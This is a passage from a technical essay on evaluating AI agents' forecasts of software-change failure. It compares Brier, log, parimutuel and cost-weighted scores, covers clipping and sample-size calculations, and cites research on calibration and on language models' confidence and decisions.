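A skill of 0 means the agent did no better than the reference, and a negative skill means it did worse. Skill is much easier to interpret than the raw Brier score, since 1,889 and 1,986 millionths both look excellent but only the first reflects any knowledge of the changes. The informed agent knows every true risk, yet its Brier skill is only 4.9%, because the remaining penalty comes from chance. Hoessly points out that perfect forecasts can score close to the reference if the true risks are all similar, so a skill near zero doesn't prove that an agent is poor.

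As MacKay explains, turning a proper score into a skill score can make it improper, because the reference's score also depends on the outcomes. Suppose a company makes 700 changes a week, calculates skill every week, and averages the results. The reference's Brier score is 0.000004 in a week without failures, but about 0.0014 in a week with one failure. Dividing by these scores gives errors in the week without failures about 350 times as much weight, so the average favours forecasts that are too low. The company should calculate skill once, over the whole record, and use unscaled scores to rank agents.

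*Pitfalls and potentials in simulation studies* (2022) similarly advises that scaling helps to compare results across base rates but is less useful for comparing methods at the same base rate. In its smallest simulated datasets with rare events, one prediction method scored better than two others on the scaled Brier score but worse on the raw score.

### Jewson's objection to the Brier score

Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening. One forecaster always says 0% and another always says 25%. Their expected Brier penalties exceed the minimum by 0.10² = 0.01 and 0.15² = 0.0225, so the forecaster who says 0% has the better expected score.

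Jewson (2018), in *The problem with the Brier score*, considers this the wrong answer, because the first forecaster has declared impossible something that happens one time in ten, while the second has given a fairly low probability to a fairly unlikely event. The problem is more striking for rarer events. If the true chance is 1 in 1,000, a forecast of 0% gets a better Brier score on average than a forecast of 1 in 400. Jewson argues that meteorologists should replace the Brier score with the likelihood, the probability that the forecasts gave to everything that happened, which ranks forecasters in the same order as the log score. He acknowledges that his case rests on intuition, and he limits it to people who don't know in advance which decisions they will base on the forecasts.

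Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2022) describe the same behaviour in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, but do not treat it as a defect. For any true risk below 50%, a forecast of 0% gets a better expected Brier score than any forecast more than twice the true risk, because the Brier score penalises absolute error, whereas the log score penalises relative error. They think the choice of score depends on what the forecasts are for. The log score may suit an alarm system, where overconfidence can lead to deaths, while the Brier score may suit tasks where the log score's severe penalty is undesirable, such as deciding how much weight to give each model in a combined forecast.

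The next table shows how much each score adds to the minimum expected penalty when the true risk is 0.2%.

| Forecast | Extra Brier penalty (millionths) | Extra log penalty (millionths) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | infinite |
| 0.02% | 3.2 | 2,807 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 387 |
| 0.2% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4% | 4 | 616 |
| 2% | 324 | 13,559 |

Under the Brier score, it hardly matters whether an agent says 0.02% or 0%, and a forecast ten times too high costs a hundred times as much as one ten times too low. For rare failures, the extra log penalty is approximately

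*q*(*r* − 1 − ln *r*),

where *r* is the forecast divided by the true risk *q*. It therefore depends on the factor by which the forecast is wrong. But the log score also treats overestimates more harshly than underestimates by the same factor. A forecast ten times too high costs about five times as much as one ten times too low, and a forecast would have to be more than 2,000 times too low to cost as much as the one that is ten times too high. The log score punishes overconfidence severely only when forecasts are extremely close to zero.

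Both scores can be written as averages of losses over all possible decision thresholds, but the log score gives much more weight to thresholds near zero. The log score is the better choice for a company that cares whether a risk is 0.02% or 0.2%, because the Brier score barely differs between those two predictions. If the company would treat the two risks identically, this weakness of the Brier score does little harm.

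### Forecasts of 0% and clipping

If an agent gives a change a 0% chance of failure and the change fails, the log penalty is infinite, and so is the agent's average penalty, however good its other forecasts are. Merkle and Steyvers, in *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, note that some researchers consider this a disadvantage. Others see the log score's sensitivity to extreme errors as an advantage, because it matches the preferences of a gambler who values money on a logarithmic scale and so would never risk losing everything.

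Extreme forecasts can change rankings even when the log score's penalty is finite. Merkle and Steyvers compared ten people who forecast the same 21 world events. The correlation between the Brier and log rankings was only 0.15. The person ranked third by Brier score came last by log score, after a few extreme forecasts turned out wrong.

An agent's 0% forecast may only be a small probability rounded down. A common fix is clipping, which raises every forecast below a chosen floor to that floor. Clipping keeps the log score finite, but the choice of floor can change how the agents rank. The table gives the five agents' log scores at different floors.

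| Agent | No floor | Floor of 0.01% | Floor of 0.1% | Floor of 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always zero | infinite | 0.0184 | 0.0147 | 0.0144 |
| Constant | 0.0144 | 0.0144 | 0.0144 | 0.0144 |
| Informed | 0.0111 | 0.0111 | 0.0111 | 0.0114 |
| Hundredfold too low | 0.0183 | 0.0161 | 0.0147 | 0.0144 |
| Backwards | 0.0150 | 0.0150 | 0.0150 | 0.0144 |

The always-zero agent ranks last with a floor of 0.01%. With a floor of 0.1%, it ranks above the backwards agent, because clipping has replaced its forecasts with much better ones. With a floor of 0.2%, four of the five agents have identical forecasts and scores.

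A very low floor has the opposite problem, because a single failure can add a lot to an agent's total penalty. The constant agent's log penalties add up to about 144 over 10,000 changes, while one failure after a forecast of one in a million adds 13.8. If that failure was a labelling error, the agent is penalised for someone else's mistake.

Clipping keeps the log score proper but not strictly proper, because an agent that believes the risk is below the floor gets the same score for any forecast below it. The company should choose the floor before it sees any forecasts and set it well below the smallest risk that could affect a decision. It should also report how many failures had clipped forecasts and check whether a floor ten times lower would change the ranking.

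Alternatively, the company can refuse forecasts of exactly 0% and ask again. MacKay says statisticians sometimes call this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to "think it possible you may be mistaken". A "1 in X" format excludes 0% automatically.

### Comparing two agents on the same changes

A comparison is fairest when both agents forecast the same changes. The company subtracts one agent's penalty from the other's for each change, then averages the differences. Most of the variation that made the separate scores noisy cancels out because both agents face the same failures.

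Suppose one agent always forecasts 0.1% and another always forecasts 0.2%. When a change does not fail, the first agent's Brier penalty is lower by 0.000003. When a change fails, the first agent's penalty is higher by 0.001997. If a share *y* of the changes fails, the average difference is

−0.000003 + 0.002*y*.

The two agents have equal Brier scores when *y* is 0.15%, halfway between their forecasts. Above that rate, the 0.2% agent has the better Brier score. The same calculation for the log score gives −0.0010015 + 0.69415*y*, which is zero at about 0.144%.

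To separate the agents at two standard errors, the true rate *q* has to be two standard errors away from the break-even rate *c*. The observed failure rate has a standard error of √(*q*(1 − *q*)/*n*), so the company needs

*n* = 4*q*(1 − *q*)/(*q* − *c*)².

If the true rate is 0.2%, the numerator is 0.007984. Dividing it by 0.0005² gives about 31,900 predictions for the Brier score. For the log score, the distance from the break-even rate is about 0.000557, which gives about 25,700. At 100 changes a day, collecting that many predictions would take between eight and eleven months. Even then, the observed difference would reach two standard errors only about half the time. Raising that chance to 80% would take about twice as many predictions.

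About 10,000 predictions were enough in the earlier example for an 80% chance of detecting that a 0.1% forecast was half the true risk. Choosing between the two agents takes more predictions because the company has to distinguish the true failure rate from a point between the two forecasts, and that point is closer to the true rate than 0.1% is. The log score does not always need less data than the Brier score. If the true rate were 0.1%, separating the same agents would take about 20,400 predictions with the log score and 16,000 with the Brier score.

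Agents that disagree strongly about particular changes are easier to tell apart. Distinguishing the informed agent from the constant one at two standard errors takes about 14,700 predictions with the Brier score but only 5,600 with the log score. The constant agent gives 0.2% to changes that fail 10% of the time, which is a large relative error.

Seismologists have the same difficulty with rare events. They divide a region into cells and forecast the earthquakes in each, and *Comparative evaluation of earthquake forecasting models* (2024) notes that the vast majority of cells in short-term forecasts contain none. Serafini and colleagues compared two forecasts for 10,000 cells. One gave every cell a 0.1% chance of an earthquake, which implies about 10 earthquakes in total, and the other gave every cell 0.033%, which implies about 3.3. The researchers calculated an exact 95% interval for the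 difference in scores and preferred one forecast only if the interval excluded zero.

The Brier score would justify preferring the 0.1% forecast only if more than 12 earthquakes occurred, and the 0.033% forecast only if fewer than 2 did. The log score lowers the upper limit from 12 to 11. If the true rate is 0.1%, the Brier score supports neither forecast 79% of the time, and the log score 70% of the time. If the true rate is 0.033%, both scores support neither forecast about 85% of the time. Most such experiments would therefore fail to separate two forecasts that differ by a factor of three. Serafini and colleagues recommend doing this calculation before looking at the outcomes.

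When agents' forecasts vary from change to change, the usual method divides the standard deviation of the score differences by √*n* and assumes a normal distribution. Serafini and colleagues found this unreliable for the Brier score, so a company should check the result by simulating outcomes from the forecasts. If failures cluster, the researchers suggest the Diebold–Mariano test, which allows for correlation between the score differences.

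Small differences in Brier score often reflect luck. MacKay won his university department's 2010 football World Cup forecasting tournament by a margin of 0.002, but he estimates that it would take a margin of about 0.02 to show that the winner was the best forecaster. He also warns against rewarding only the winner, because forecasters who are slightly behind then have a reason to exaggerate their probabilities and hope to get lucky. An agent trained to finish first, rather than to minimise its average penalty, would have the same incentive.

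### The parimutuel gambling score

Some seismologists wanted a score that one surprising earthquake could not dominate. Zechar and Zhuang (2014), in *A parimutuel gambling perspective to compare probabilistic seismicity forecasts*, give the example of a forecast that does very well on 99 out of 100 earthquakes but gives the other one an extremely small probability. Likelihood scoring can rank this forecast below one that was mediocre on all 100.

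Their alternative works like a racetrack betting pool. For each cell, every forecaster bets one unit, divided between the possible outcomes in proportion to the forecast probabilities. The forecasters who bet on what happened then share the pot. If there are *k* forecasters and forecaster *j* gave the actual outcome a probability of *a*ⱼ, that forecaster's net return is

*k* × *a*ⱼ/(*a*₁ + … + *a*ₖ) − 1.

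Nobody can lose more than one unit on a cell. The method needs no separate reference model, and forecasters can skip any cell.

With two forecasters competing directly, the score is proper, and on average it ranks them as the Brier score does. With three or more, it is improper. Serafini and colleagues show that forecaster *j*'s expected return is

(*p*ⱼ − *m*)(*q* − *m*)/[*m*(1 − *m*)],

where *p*ⱼ is the forecast, *m* the average of all the forecasts and *q* the true risk. If the average is too high, the second factor is negative, so the lowest forecast wins, however far below the truth it is. If the average is too low, the highest forecast wins.

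Suppose three agents forecast the risk of failure for 10,000 changes, each with a true risk of 0.2%. The agents always forecast 0%, 0.2% and 1% respectively, so the average forecast is 0.4%. The 0% agent loses one unit on each of the 20 expected failures but gains 0.004 on each of the other 9,980 changes, so it ends about 20 units ahead. The 0.2% agent ends about 10 ahead, and the 1% agent ends about 30 behind. Without the 1% agent, the 0.2% agent would win. If the third agent forecast 0.3%, the average would fall below the true risk and that agent would win.

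Scoring each forecaster in a separate contest against a common reference does not solve the problem. Serafini and colleagues repeated their 10,000-cell comparison this way, with a reference forecast of 0.5%. When the true rate was 0.1%, the 0.033% forecast wrongly received the better score a third of the time, and the correct forecast almost never did.

Zechar and Zhuang applied the score to a five-year experiment in and around California, which covered 314,962 combinations of location and magnitude and had 31 qualifying earthquakes. The contest for main shocks excluded aftershocks and had 11 forecasts. Its winner was the same as in an earlier analysis that used a form of the log score. In the contest that included aftershocks, the top two forecasts swapped places, but neither analysis found a significant difference between them. An improper score can therefore still rank a good forecast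 first, but the forecasts and outcomes alone don't show whether it has.

According to Serafini and colleagues, researchers have used the gambling score to evaluate global and Italian forecasts in settings where it is improper, and it was one of three scores used to weight the models in a new Italian seismic hazard map. The score favours forecasts that differ from the average in the direction of the truth, even if they overshoot it by a lot. It can therefore reward false reassurance when most forecasts are too high and false alarms when most are too low. Serafini and colleagues recommend the Brier and log scores instead, which need only the same forecasts and outcomes.

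## Whether unequal costs justify a different loss

A missed failure may cost a company hundreds of times as much as an unnecessary review, but the Brier and log scores don't account for either cost. There are two common ways to build costs into a score. An outcome-weighted loss multiplies the penalty by a constant whenever a failure occurs. A threshold-weighted loss counts errors at the decision thresholds that matter to the company. Both are called "cost weighting", but only the outcome-weighted loss rewards agents for exaggerating the risk.

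### Multiplying the penalty for failures

Suppose a company multiplies an agent's Brier penalty by *w* whenever a change fails. If the agent believes the risk is *p* and states *r*, its expected penalty is

*wp*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*².

This is lowest when

*r* = *wp* / (*wp* + 1 − *p*).

The log score gives the same answer. The agent does best by reporting its true odds multiplied by *w*. The table shows the best report when *w* is 100.

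| What the agent believes | What it should state |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1.0% |
| 0.1% | 9.1% |
| 0.2% | 17% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 10% | 92% |

An honest, informed agent can therefore score worse than an uninformed one. In the invented example with 100 risky changes and 9,900 safe ones, the informed agent honestly forecasts 10% for the risky changes and 0.1% for the safe ones, and its expected weighted Brier score is 0.180. The uninformed agent, which forecasts 17% for every change, gets a better (lower) score of 0.166.

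A company that trains an agent this way and then treats its forecasts as probabilities counts the cost of failure twice. With the $200 precaution and $20,000 failure used earlier, the precaution is worth taking when the probability of failure is above 1%. An agent trained with *w* = 100 would state 9.1% for the safe changes, so the company would take the precaution for all 10,000 changes and spend $2 million. With honest forecasts, it would take the precaution only for the 100 risky changes, and its total cost, including failures among the safe changes, would be about $218,000.

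If the company knows *w*, it can easily undo the distortion by dividing the stated odds by *w*, as in the earlier conversion for tests with planted faults. It can also leave the forecasts alone and move the cut-off. If *w* is 99, a belief of 1% becomes a report of 50%, so acting on reports above 50% gives the same decisions as acting on beliefs above 1%. Outcome weights do little harm in a system that only outputs "review" or "merge", but they badly mislead anyone who reads the output as a probability.

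Weights that depend only on what the company knew beforehand don't cause this problem. If errors on payment changes count ten times as much as errors on internal tools, whether or not the change fails, the agent still minimises its expected penalty on each change by stating its true belief. But the weight must not depend on the forecast, because the agent could then lower the weight by changing its forecast.

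### Judging forecasts only after a disaster

Scoring only the changes that failed is the extreme form of outcome weighting, since successes get no weight. An agent that gives every change a 100% chance of failure would then get a perfect score.

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) describes how common it is to judge forecasts only after catastrophes. Forecasters who are judged this way do best by always predicting a catastrophe. After an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila, Italy, in 2009, a court sentenced six scientists and a government official to six years in prison in a case about the lack of a public warning. Italy's supreme court acquitted the scientists in 2015.

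Lerch and colleagues demonstrated the effect with 10,000 simulated observations, each drawn from a normal distribution with a different mean. A "perfect" forecaster knew each mean, and an "unconditional" forecaster knew only the overall distribution. An "extremist" knew each mean but added 2.5 to every forecast. Lower numbers are better in every column of the table.

| Forecaster | Average error, all cases | Average error, highest 5% | Log score, all cases | Log score, highest 5% |
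|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.64 | 1.35 | 1.22 | 2.30 |
| Unconditional | 0.80 | 2.04 | 1.42 | 3.03 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 | 5.90 | 1.88 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall but ranks first when only the highest 5% of outcomes are scored. When Lerch and colleagues used proper scores that emphasise high values, the perfect forecaster ranked first again. The reversal also disappeared when the outcomes were easy to predict. Software failures are usually hard to predict, so incident reviews are prone to this error.

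Someone reviewing the incidents in the invented example would find that the informed agent had rated ten of the 20 failed changes at 0.1%, and might conclude that it was badly overconfident. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (Tichy, 2023) uses supermarket sales to explain the mistake. Any item that sold nothing on a given day was bound to have a forecast that was too high, because a sales forecast can't be negative. Tichy recommends grouping cases by forecast and then checking the outcomes. Here that means counting the failures among all 9,900 changes rated at 0.1%, where about ten would be expected and ten occurred.

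### Weighting by decision threshold

Suppose a review costs *K* and always prevents a failure that would cost *L*. With perfect foresight, the company would review only the changes that were going to fail. Compared with that ideal, each unnecessary review wastes *K*, and each missed failure costs an extra *L* − *K*. Dividing by *L* turns these into *c* and 1 − *c*, where *c* = *K*/*L* is the decision threshold. The loss at threshold *c* is therefore

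- *c* if the forecast is above *c* and the change does not fail,
- 1 − *c* if the forecast is below *c* and the change fails,
- 0 otherwise.

Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, trace this cost model to a 1922 paper on weather warnings by A. Ångström. If the true risk is *p*, reviewing has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*c* and not reviewing has an expected loss of *p*(1 − *c*), so reviewing is better exactly when *p* is above *c*. An honest forecast therefore minimizes the expected loss, which makes the loss proper. It is not strictly proper, because any other forecast on the same side of *c* leads to the same decision.

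Accuracy with a 50% cut-off is a special case, in which an unnecessary review counts as much as a missed failure. Flores and colleagues used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences on machine learning, fairness and health. At two of these conferences, more than half of the papers on yes-or-no classifiers reported accuracy. Few papers used proper scoring rules such as the Brier score.

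The statistician Mark Schervish showed in 1989 that, apart from technical exceptions, every proper score is a weighted sum of these single-threshold losses:

score = ∫ *v*(*c*) × (loss at threshold *c*) d*c*,

where *c* runs from 0 to 1 and the weight *v*(*c*) is never negative. Reid and Williamson (2009), in *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments*, describe the single-threshold losses as the "primitive" losses from which proper scores are built. Zhu, Zheng and Chan (2024), in *Weighted Brier Score*, note that a score is strictly proper only if its weight is positive at practically every threshold.

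For the Brier score, the weight is the same everywhere. If a change fails after a forecast of *r*, the forecast was too low for every threshold above *r*. Adding up those losses gives

∫ (1 − *c*) d*c* from *r* to 1 = ½(1 − *r*)²,

which is half the Brier penalty. If the change doesn't fail, the losses at thresholds below *r* add up to ½*r*², again half the penalty. A constant weight of 2 therefore gives the full Brier score.

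For the log score, the weight is 1/(*c*(1 − *c*)), which grows without limit as the threshold *c* approaches 0 or 1. The losses after a failure then add up to ∫ (1/*c*) d*c* from *r* to 1, which equals −ln *r*, the log penalty.

The two scores therefore weight decision thresholds very differently. The Brier score gives thresholds between 10% and 90% about 89 times as much total weight as thresholds between 0.1% and 1%, while the log score gives them only 1.9 times as much. A company whose precautions cost far less than failures will have thresholds in the lower range, where the Brier score places very little weight.

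The representation also explains Jewson's example, in which a forecast of 0% beats one of 25% on the Brier score when the true risk is 10%. The 0% forecast leads to wrong decisions at thresholds between 0% and 10%, while the 25% forecast does so over a wider range, from 10% to 25%. For a company with a threshold of 5%, the 25% forecast is better despite its worse Brier score.

### The same two agents at different review costs

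Suppose two agents forecast whether each of the invented company's 10,000 changes will fail. The true risk is 10% for the 100 risky changes and 0.1% for the rest. Agent A forecasts 4% for the risky changes and 0.1% for the rest, so it underestimates the risk of the risky ones. Agent B forecasts 10% for the risky changes and 0.4% for the rest, so it overestimates the risk of the safe ones.

B has the better expected Brier score (1,898 millionths against 1,925 for A), but A has the better log score (0.0114 against 0.0127). B's fourfold overestimate for 9,900 changes incurs a large penalty under the log score but a small one under the Brier score, because the overestimate is only 0.3 percentage points.

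The cost of a review determines which agent saves the company more money. We assume in the next table that a failure costs $20,000 and that a review would always prevent it.

| Cost of a review | Threshold | Total cost with A | Total cost with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 0.25% | $203,000 | $500,000 |
| $200 | 1% | $218,000 | $218,000 |
| $1,000 | 5% | $398,000 | $298,000 |

With $50 reviews, A's forecasts lead the company to review the 100 risky changes for $5,000 and accept 9.9 failures among the others, which cost $198,000. B's forecasts are all above the threshold, so the company reviews everything for $500,000. Reviewing nothing would have been better, because all 19.9 failures would cost $398,000. With $1,000 reviews, A's forecasts are all below the threshold, so the company reviews nothing. B's forecasts lead it to review the risky changes, which costs $100,000 and prevents about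 $200,000 of damage.

A is better for thresholds between 0.1% and 0.4%, and B is better between 4% and 10%. At every other threshold, both agents lead to the same decisions. A Murphy diagram shows this by plotting each agent's average loss at every threshold. As Dimitriadis and colleagues explain, if one agent's curve is never above the other's, that agent is at least as good under every proper score. The curves for A and B cross, so the choice between them depends on how much weight each threshold gets.

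Outcome weighting would lead the company to choose the wrong agent here. With $50 reviews, a missed failure costs an extra $19,950, or 399 times as much as an unnecessary review. If the company multiplied the Brier penalty for failures by 399, B would score 0.715 and A 0.762, so it would choose B and pay $297,000 more. The cost ratio is correct, but B gets the better weighted score by overstating the risk.

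These calculations assume that the company can review as many changes as it likes. If it has time for only 100 reviews, it should review the 100 changes with the highest forecasts, which are the same for A and B. When the number of reviews is fixed, Flores and colleagues recommend ranking measures, such as the share of reviewed changes that would have failed.

### The case for scoring decisions directly

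Some medical statisticians think a model should be judged by the decisions it leads to. Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017), in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, consider cancer patients who have a 20% chance that the disease has spread to their lymph nodes. Removing the nodes does relatively little harm, while missing the spread leads to a recurrence. One test detects 95% of cases but gives a false positive for 50% of patients without spread. Another detects 50% of cases and gives a false positive for 5% of patients without spread.

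Assel and colleagues argue that doctors should choose the more sensitive test. But if a positive result is treated as a forecast of 100% and a negative one as 0%, the sensitive test has a Brier score of 0.41 and the specific test has 0.14, where lower is better. The specific test still scores better, at 0.117 compared with 0.139, if each result is first converted into the actual probability of disease.

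They recommend net benefit instead:

net benefit = true positives − false positives × *c*/(1 − *c*),

where both counts are shares of all patients. At a threshold of 5%, an unnecessary operation counts as one nineteenth of a correctly treated case. The sensitive test has a net benefit of 0.169 and the specific one 0.098. Operating on everyone has a net benefit of 0.158, which is also better than the specific test, although its Brier score is a terrible 0.80.

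In the example with $50 reviews, agent A has about 10 true positives and 90 false positives. Each false positive counts as 50/19,950 of a true positive, so A's net benefit equals catching 9.8 failures in 10,000 changes with no false positives. B catches all 19.9 failures but has so many false positives that its net benefit is −5.1 failures. Multiplying by $19,950 shows that, compared with reviewing nothing, A saves $195,000 and B loses $102,000.

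Zhu and colleagues show that net benefit and the single-threshold loss rank forecasters in the same order at any given threshold. The argument is therefore about how much weight each threshold should get. In the lymph-node example, the two tests have equal net benefit at a threshold of 20%, and the specific test is better at every higher threshold. The Brier score favours the specific test because it gives most weight to thresholds that no doctor would use for this operation. Assel and Vickers (2025), in *The F score ranks diagnostic tests and prediction models inconsistently*, make a similar objection to the popular F score, which combines the share of positive results that are right with the share of cases detected.

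Flores and colleagues accept the criticism and suggest limiting the Brier score to plausible thresholds. Suppose the threshold could be anywhere between *a* and *b*. The evaluator raises any forecast below *a* to *a* and lowers any forecast above *b* to *b*. If *r*′ is the resulting forecast, the average loss over that range is

- [(1 − *r*′)² − (1 − *b*)²] / [2(*b* − *a*)] if the change fails,
- [*r*′² − *a*²] / [2(*b* − *a*)] if it does not.

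Agent A scores better for thresholds between 0.1% and 1%, which correspond to review costs of $20 to $200. Over 10,000 changes, using B instead would cost the company an average of $99,000 more. Agent B scores better for thresholds between 2% and 20%, where using A instead would cost an average of $20,000 more.

Flores and colleagues applied the method to models that predict breast cancer. Guidelines differ on how high a woman's risk should be before doctors recommend the preventive drug tamoxifen, with suggested thresholds from 1.66% to 3%. The researchers trained one model to focus on a threshold of 2%. Its ordinary Brier score was much worse than the three other models', 0.0415 against 0.0263, but its score within the 1.66% to 3% range was about 18% better than theirs. It also ranked first on the version of the log score limited to that range.

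Zhu and colleagues prefer smooth weights from a beta distribution, which can concentrate weight around a likely threshold without ruling out any others, so the score stays strictly proper. For example, Beta(2, 100) peaks at 1% and puts 94% of its weight between 0.25% and 5%. If the loss from a failure is fixed at $20,000, A would cost the company on average about $8,000 more than the informed agent under these weights, and B about $20,000 more. Agent A therefore does better than B, although B has the better ordinary Brier score.

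### The case for strictly proper scores

A company often has to choose an agent before it knows what its costs will be. If reviews cost $1,000 today, it will choose B. If an automated reviewer later cuts the price to $50, using B's forecasts will cost the company $500,000, compared with $203,000 for A's.

Users of the same forecast can also have different thresholds at the same time. Zhu and colleagues give the example of cancer surgery, where successful treatment gives a younger patient more years of life. A younger patient might reasonably choose surgery at a 10% risk of progression and an older one at 20%, so if the forecast were 15%, only the younger patient would choose surgery. In a software company, the thresholds of the payments team and the team that maintains an internal wiki might differ by much more.

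A single threshold also hides large errors. At a threshold of 0.25%, forecasts of 1% and 90% both lead to a review and get the same score. The difference matters a great deal to an engineer who uses the forecast to decide whether to wake a colleague at night. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, found a similar problem when they compared formulas for combining two probabilities. For inputs of 30% and 80%, the formulas gave results from 55% to 86%, and four of them led to the same decision at a threshold of 50%.

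Financial totals are also noisy when failures are expensive. With $50 reviews, missed failures account for $198,000 of agent A's $203,000 cost, and that amount varies by chance with a standard deviation of about $63,000. Two equally good agents can therefore have very different costs. If each catches an average of two failures that the other misses, the difference between their costs has a standard deviation of $40,000, eight times what the company spends reviewing the risky changes.

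However, scoring decisions doesn't always take more data. The table shows roughly how many predictions it takes to separate A from B at two standard errors, if both agents forecast the same changes.

| Measure | Predictions needed |
|---|---|
| Total cost with $50 reviews | 1,800 |
| Log score | 6,900 |
| Total cost with $1,000 reviews | 14,800 |
| Brier score | 71,500 |
| Total cost with $200 reviews | No number is enough |

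With $50 reviews, the agents disagree about 9,900 of the 10,000 changes, so it is soon clear which is wasting money. The figure of 1,800 is rough because 1,800 changes would include only about two failures from the safe group. With $200 reviews, the agents never disagree, so their costs are identical. The log score distinguishes them reasonably quickly whatever a review costs.

Lerch and colleagues found another advantage of the log score in simulations that compared a correct forecast distribution with a wrong one. The samples contained about five extreme observations on average. For the most extreme regions, tests based on the ordinary log score detected the difference much more often than tests based on scores that emphasised those regions. The Neyman–Pearson lemma explains why. If one of two forecasts is exactly right, the most powerful test compares the probabilities they gave to all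 the data, as the log score does, so discarding the ordinary observations loses evidence. The lemma doesn't strictly apply when both forecasts are wrong, as A and B are.

The log score has critics too, including the economist Reinhard Selten, quoted by Dimitriadis and colleagues, who thought it unacceptable to treat small differences between small probabilities as very serious. His objection is reasonable if nobody will act on those differences. But when each review costs $50, the difference between 0.1% and 0.4% costs the company $297,000.

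The best choice for most companies is therefore to use the log score as the main measure and also report total costs at a few thresholds chosen in advance. If the two measures lead to different conclusions, a company can see which assumption about costs is responsible. A company that is certain of its threshold and will use the forecasts for nothing else should rely on total cost. As with calibration, these costs should be calculated only from changes that merged without the review in question.

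### When the use is unknown

A company that publishes an agent can't know the thresholds of the people who use it. In *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, Hu and Wu (2024) propose a measure for this situation, the calibration decision loss. It is the most that any user could gain by replacing each forecast with the rate at which the event followed it. They limit each user's payoffs to between 0 and 1 so that the measure is comparable across decisions.

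Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance of rain on half the days and 60% on the other half. It rains on 20% of the first group and 80% of the second, so ECE is 0.2. Someone who takes an umbrella whenever the forecast is at least 50% loses nothing, because correcting the forecasts would not change any of their decisions. Someone with a threshold of 30% would also carry an umbrella on the days forecast at 40%, when the chance of rain is only 20%. The calibration decision loss depends on the user who would lose most from the miscalibration.

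The worst case for agent A is when a review costs just over $800, because the company skips reviewing the risky changes and loses $120,000 compared with using corrected forecasts. The worst case for B is when a review costs just under $80, because the company wastes $594,000 on unnecessary reviews. A is therefore the safer agent to give to users whose review costs are unknown, although someone who pays $1,000 per review would be better off with B.

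Hu and Wu prove that the calibration decision loss is at least the square of ECE and at most twice ECE. These bounds differ by a large factor when ECE is small. B's ECE is about 0.003, so based on the theorem alone, its decision loss could be anywhere from about 0.000009 to 0.006.

Calibration decision loss also doesn't measure discrimination, so the constant agent has a loss of zero even though it gives every change the same 0.2% risk.

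The loss can also be hard to estimate. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) shows that no finite sample is enough in general if the forecasts can take any value. Estimation becomes possible if the corrections must keep the forecasts in the same order, and the cutoff calibration error of Rossellini and colleagues covers corrections of this kind. The goal of *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) is a measure that is as easy to estimate but also covers corrections that change the order.

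Allowing only corrections that keep the forecasts in the same order can hide a serious fault. The backwards agent gives the risky changes 0.1% and the safe ones 0.2%. With $200 reviews, no correction that preserves this order would save any money, so the restricted loss at that threshold is zero. But a company that noticed the reversal could review the 100 changes with the lower forecast and save $180,000. Gopalan and colleagues prove that the loss is also practical to estimate for a broader family of corrections, which includes reversing the order.

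Their results also support a common recalibration method, isotonic regression, which was used earlier to draw reliability curves. With enough data, it produces a single set of corrected forecasts that do nearly as well on every bounded proper score as the best order-preserving correction for that score. A company can therefore recalibrate an agent once rather than separately for every user.

### Keeping costs out of the forecast

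An agent that forecast every risk correctly would get the best expected score under any proper loss. But real agents make errors, and the choice of loss determines which ones training reduces most. The log score is a good default for rare failures because it penalises relative errors in small probabilities. A threshold-weighted loss may do better if the costs are stable, as they were assumed to be for the adapted breast-cancer model. If engineers use outcome weights to give rare failures more influence in training, they should correct the agent's forecasts for those weights before anyone uses them.

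Telling a language model the costs of different errors when asking for a forecast can also distort its answer. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) asked six small models for probabilities based on evidence from 20 datasets, then asked again with the same evidence and the costs included. When the models answered without written reasoning, their probabilities shifted by roughly 16 to 24 percentage points more than random variation would explain. Between a quarter and a half of their decisions also contradicted the probabilities they had stated.

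Yamin and colleagues then trained the models to keep their original probability and apply the costs to it. When the trained models gave short answers, the shift fell to between 2 and 12 points, which is a large improvement. Even 2 points, however, is ten times the outage rate at Meta. The models were trained to match their own earlier beliefs, so the result shows that they became more consistent but doesn't establish that their probabilities were right.

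Larger models may have the opposite problem and fail to adjust to the penalty for a wrong answer. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) let models answer a question or abstain. A right answer earned one point, abstaining earned nothing, and a wrong answer lost between 0.1 and 100 points. The models' confidence and how often they answered barely changed as the penalty rose. On a very hard set of questions, scores improved for all ten models when the researchers replaced the models' decisions with the correct threshold applied to their stated confidence. GPT-5-mini's average score under high penalties, rescaled for the size of the penalty, rose from −0.54 to −0.09.

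Even so, all ten models scored below zero, the score for never answering. Their confidence was far too high, and the correct threshold can't make up for bad forecasts. Models may also be better at following a threshold than at working one out from penalties. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Gemma 3 27B abstained more often when its instructions set a higher threshold, though it gave its own confidence only about two-thirds of the weight it should have.

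The safest arrangement is to ask the agent for a probability without mentioning costs and have ordinary software compare that probability with the threshold. The company can then update the threshold when its costs change, without retraining the agent or asking it again.

The threshold also has to allow for reviews that miss faults. If a review prevents only a share *e* of failures, the threshold is

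*c* = *K* / (*eL*).

If a $50 review prevents half of all $20,000 failures, the threshold for review is 0.5% instead of 0.25%. Agent B would then no longer trigger reviews of the safe changes.

The loss *L* should be the average cost of a failure, including rare disasters. If one failure in 100 costs $2 million and the rest cost $20,000, the average is $39,800 and the threshold for a fully effective $50 review falls to about 0.13%. A record of 20 failures has an 82% chance of containing no such disaster, so the company may need industry data or expert estimates to set *L*.

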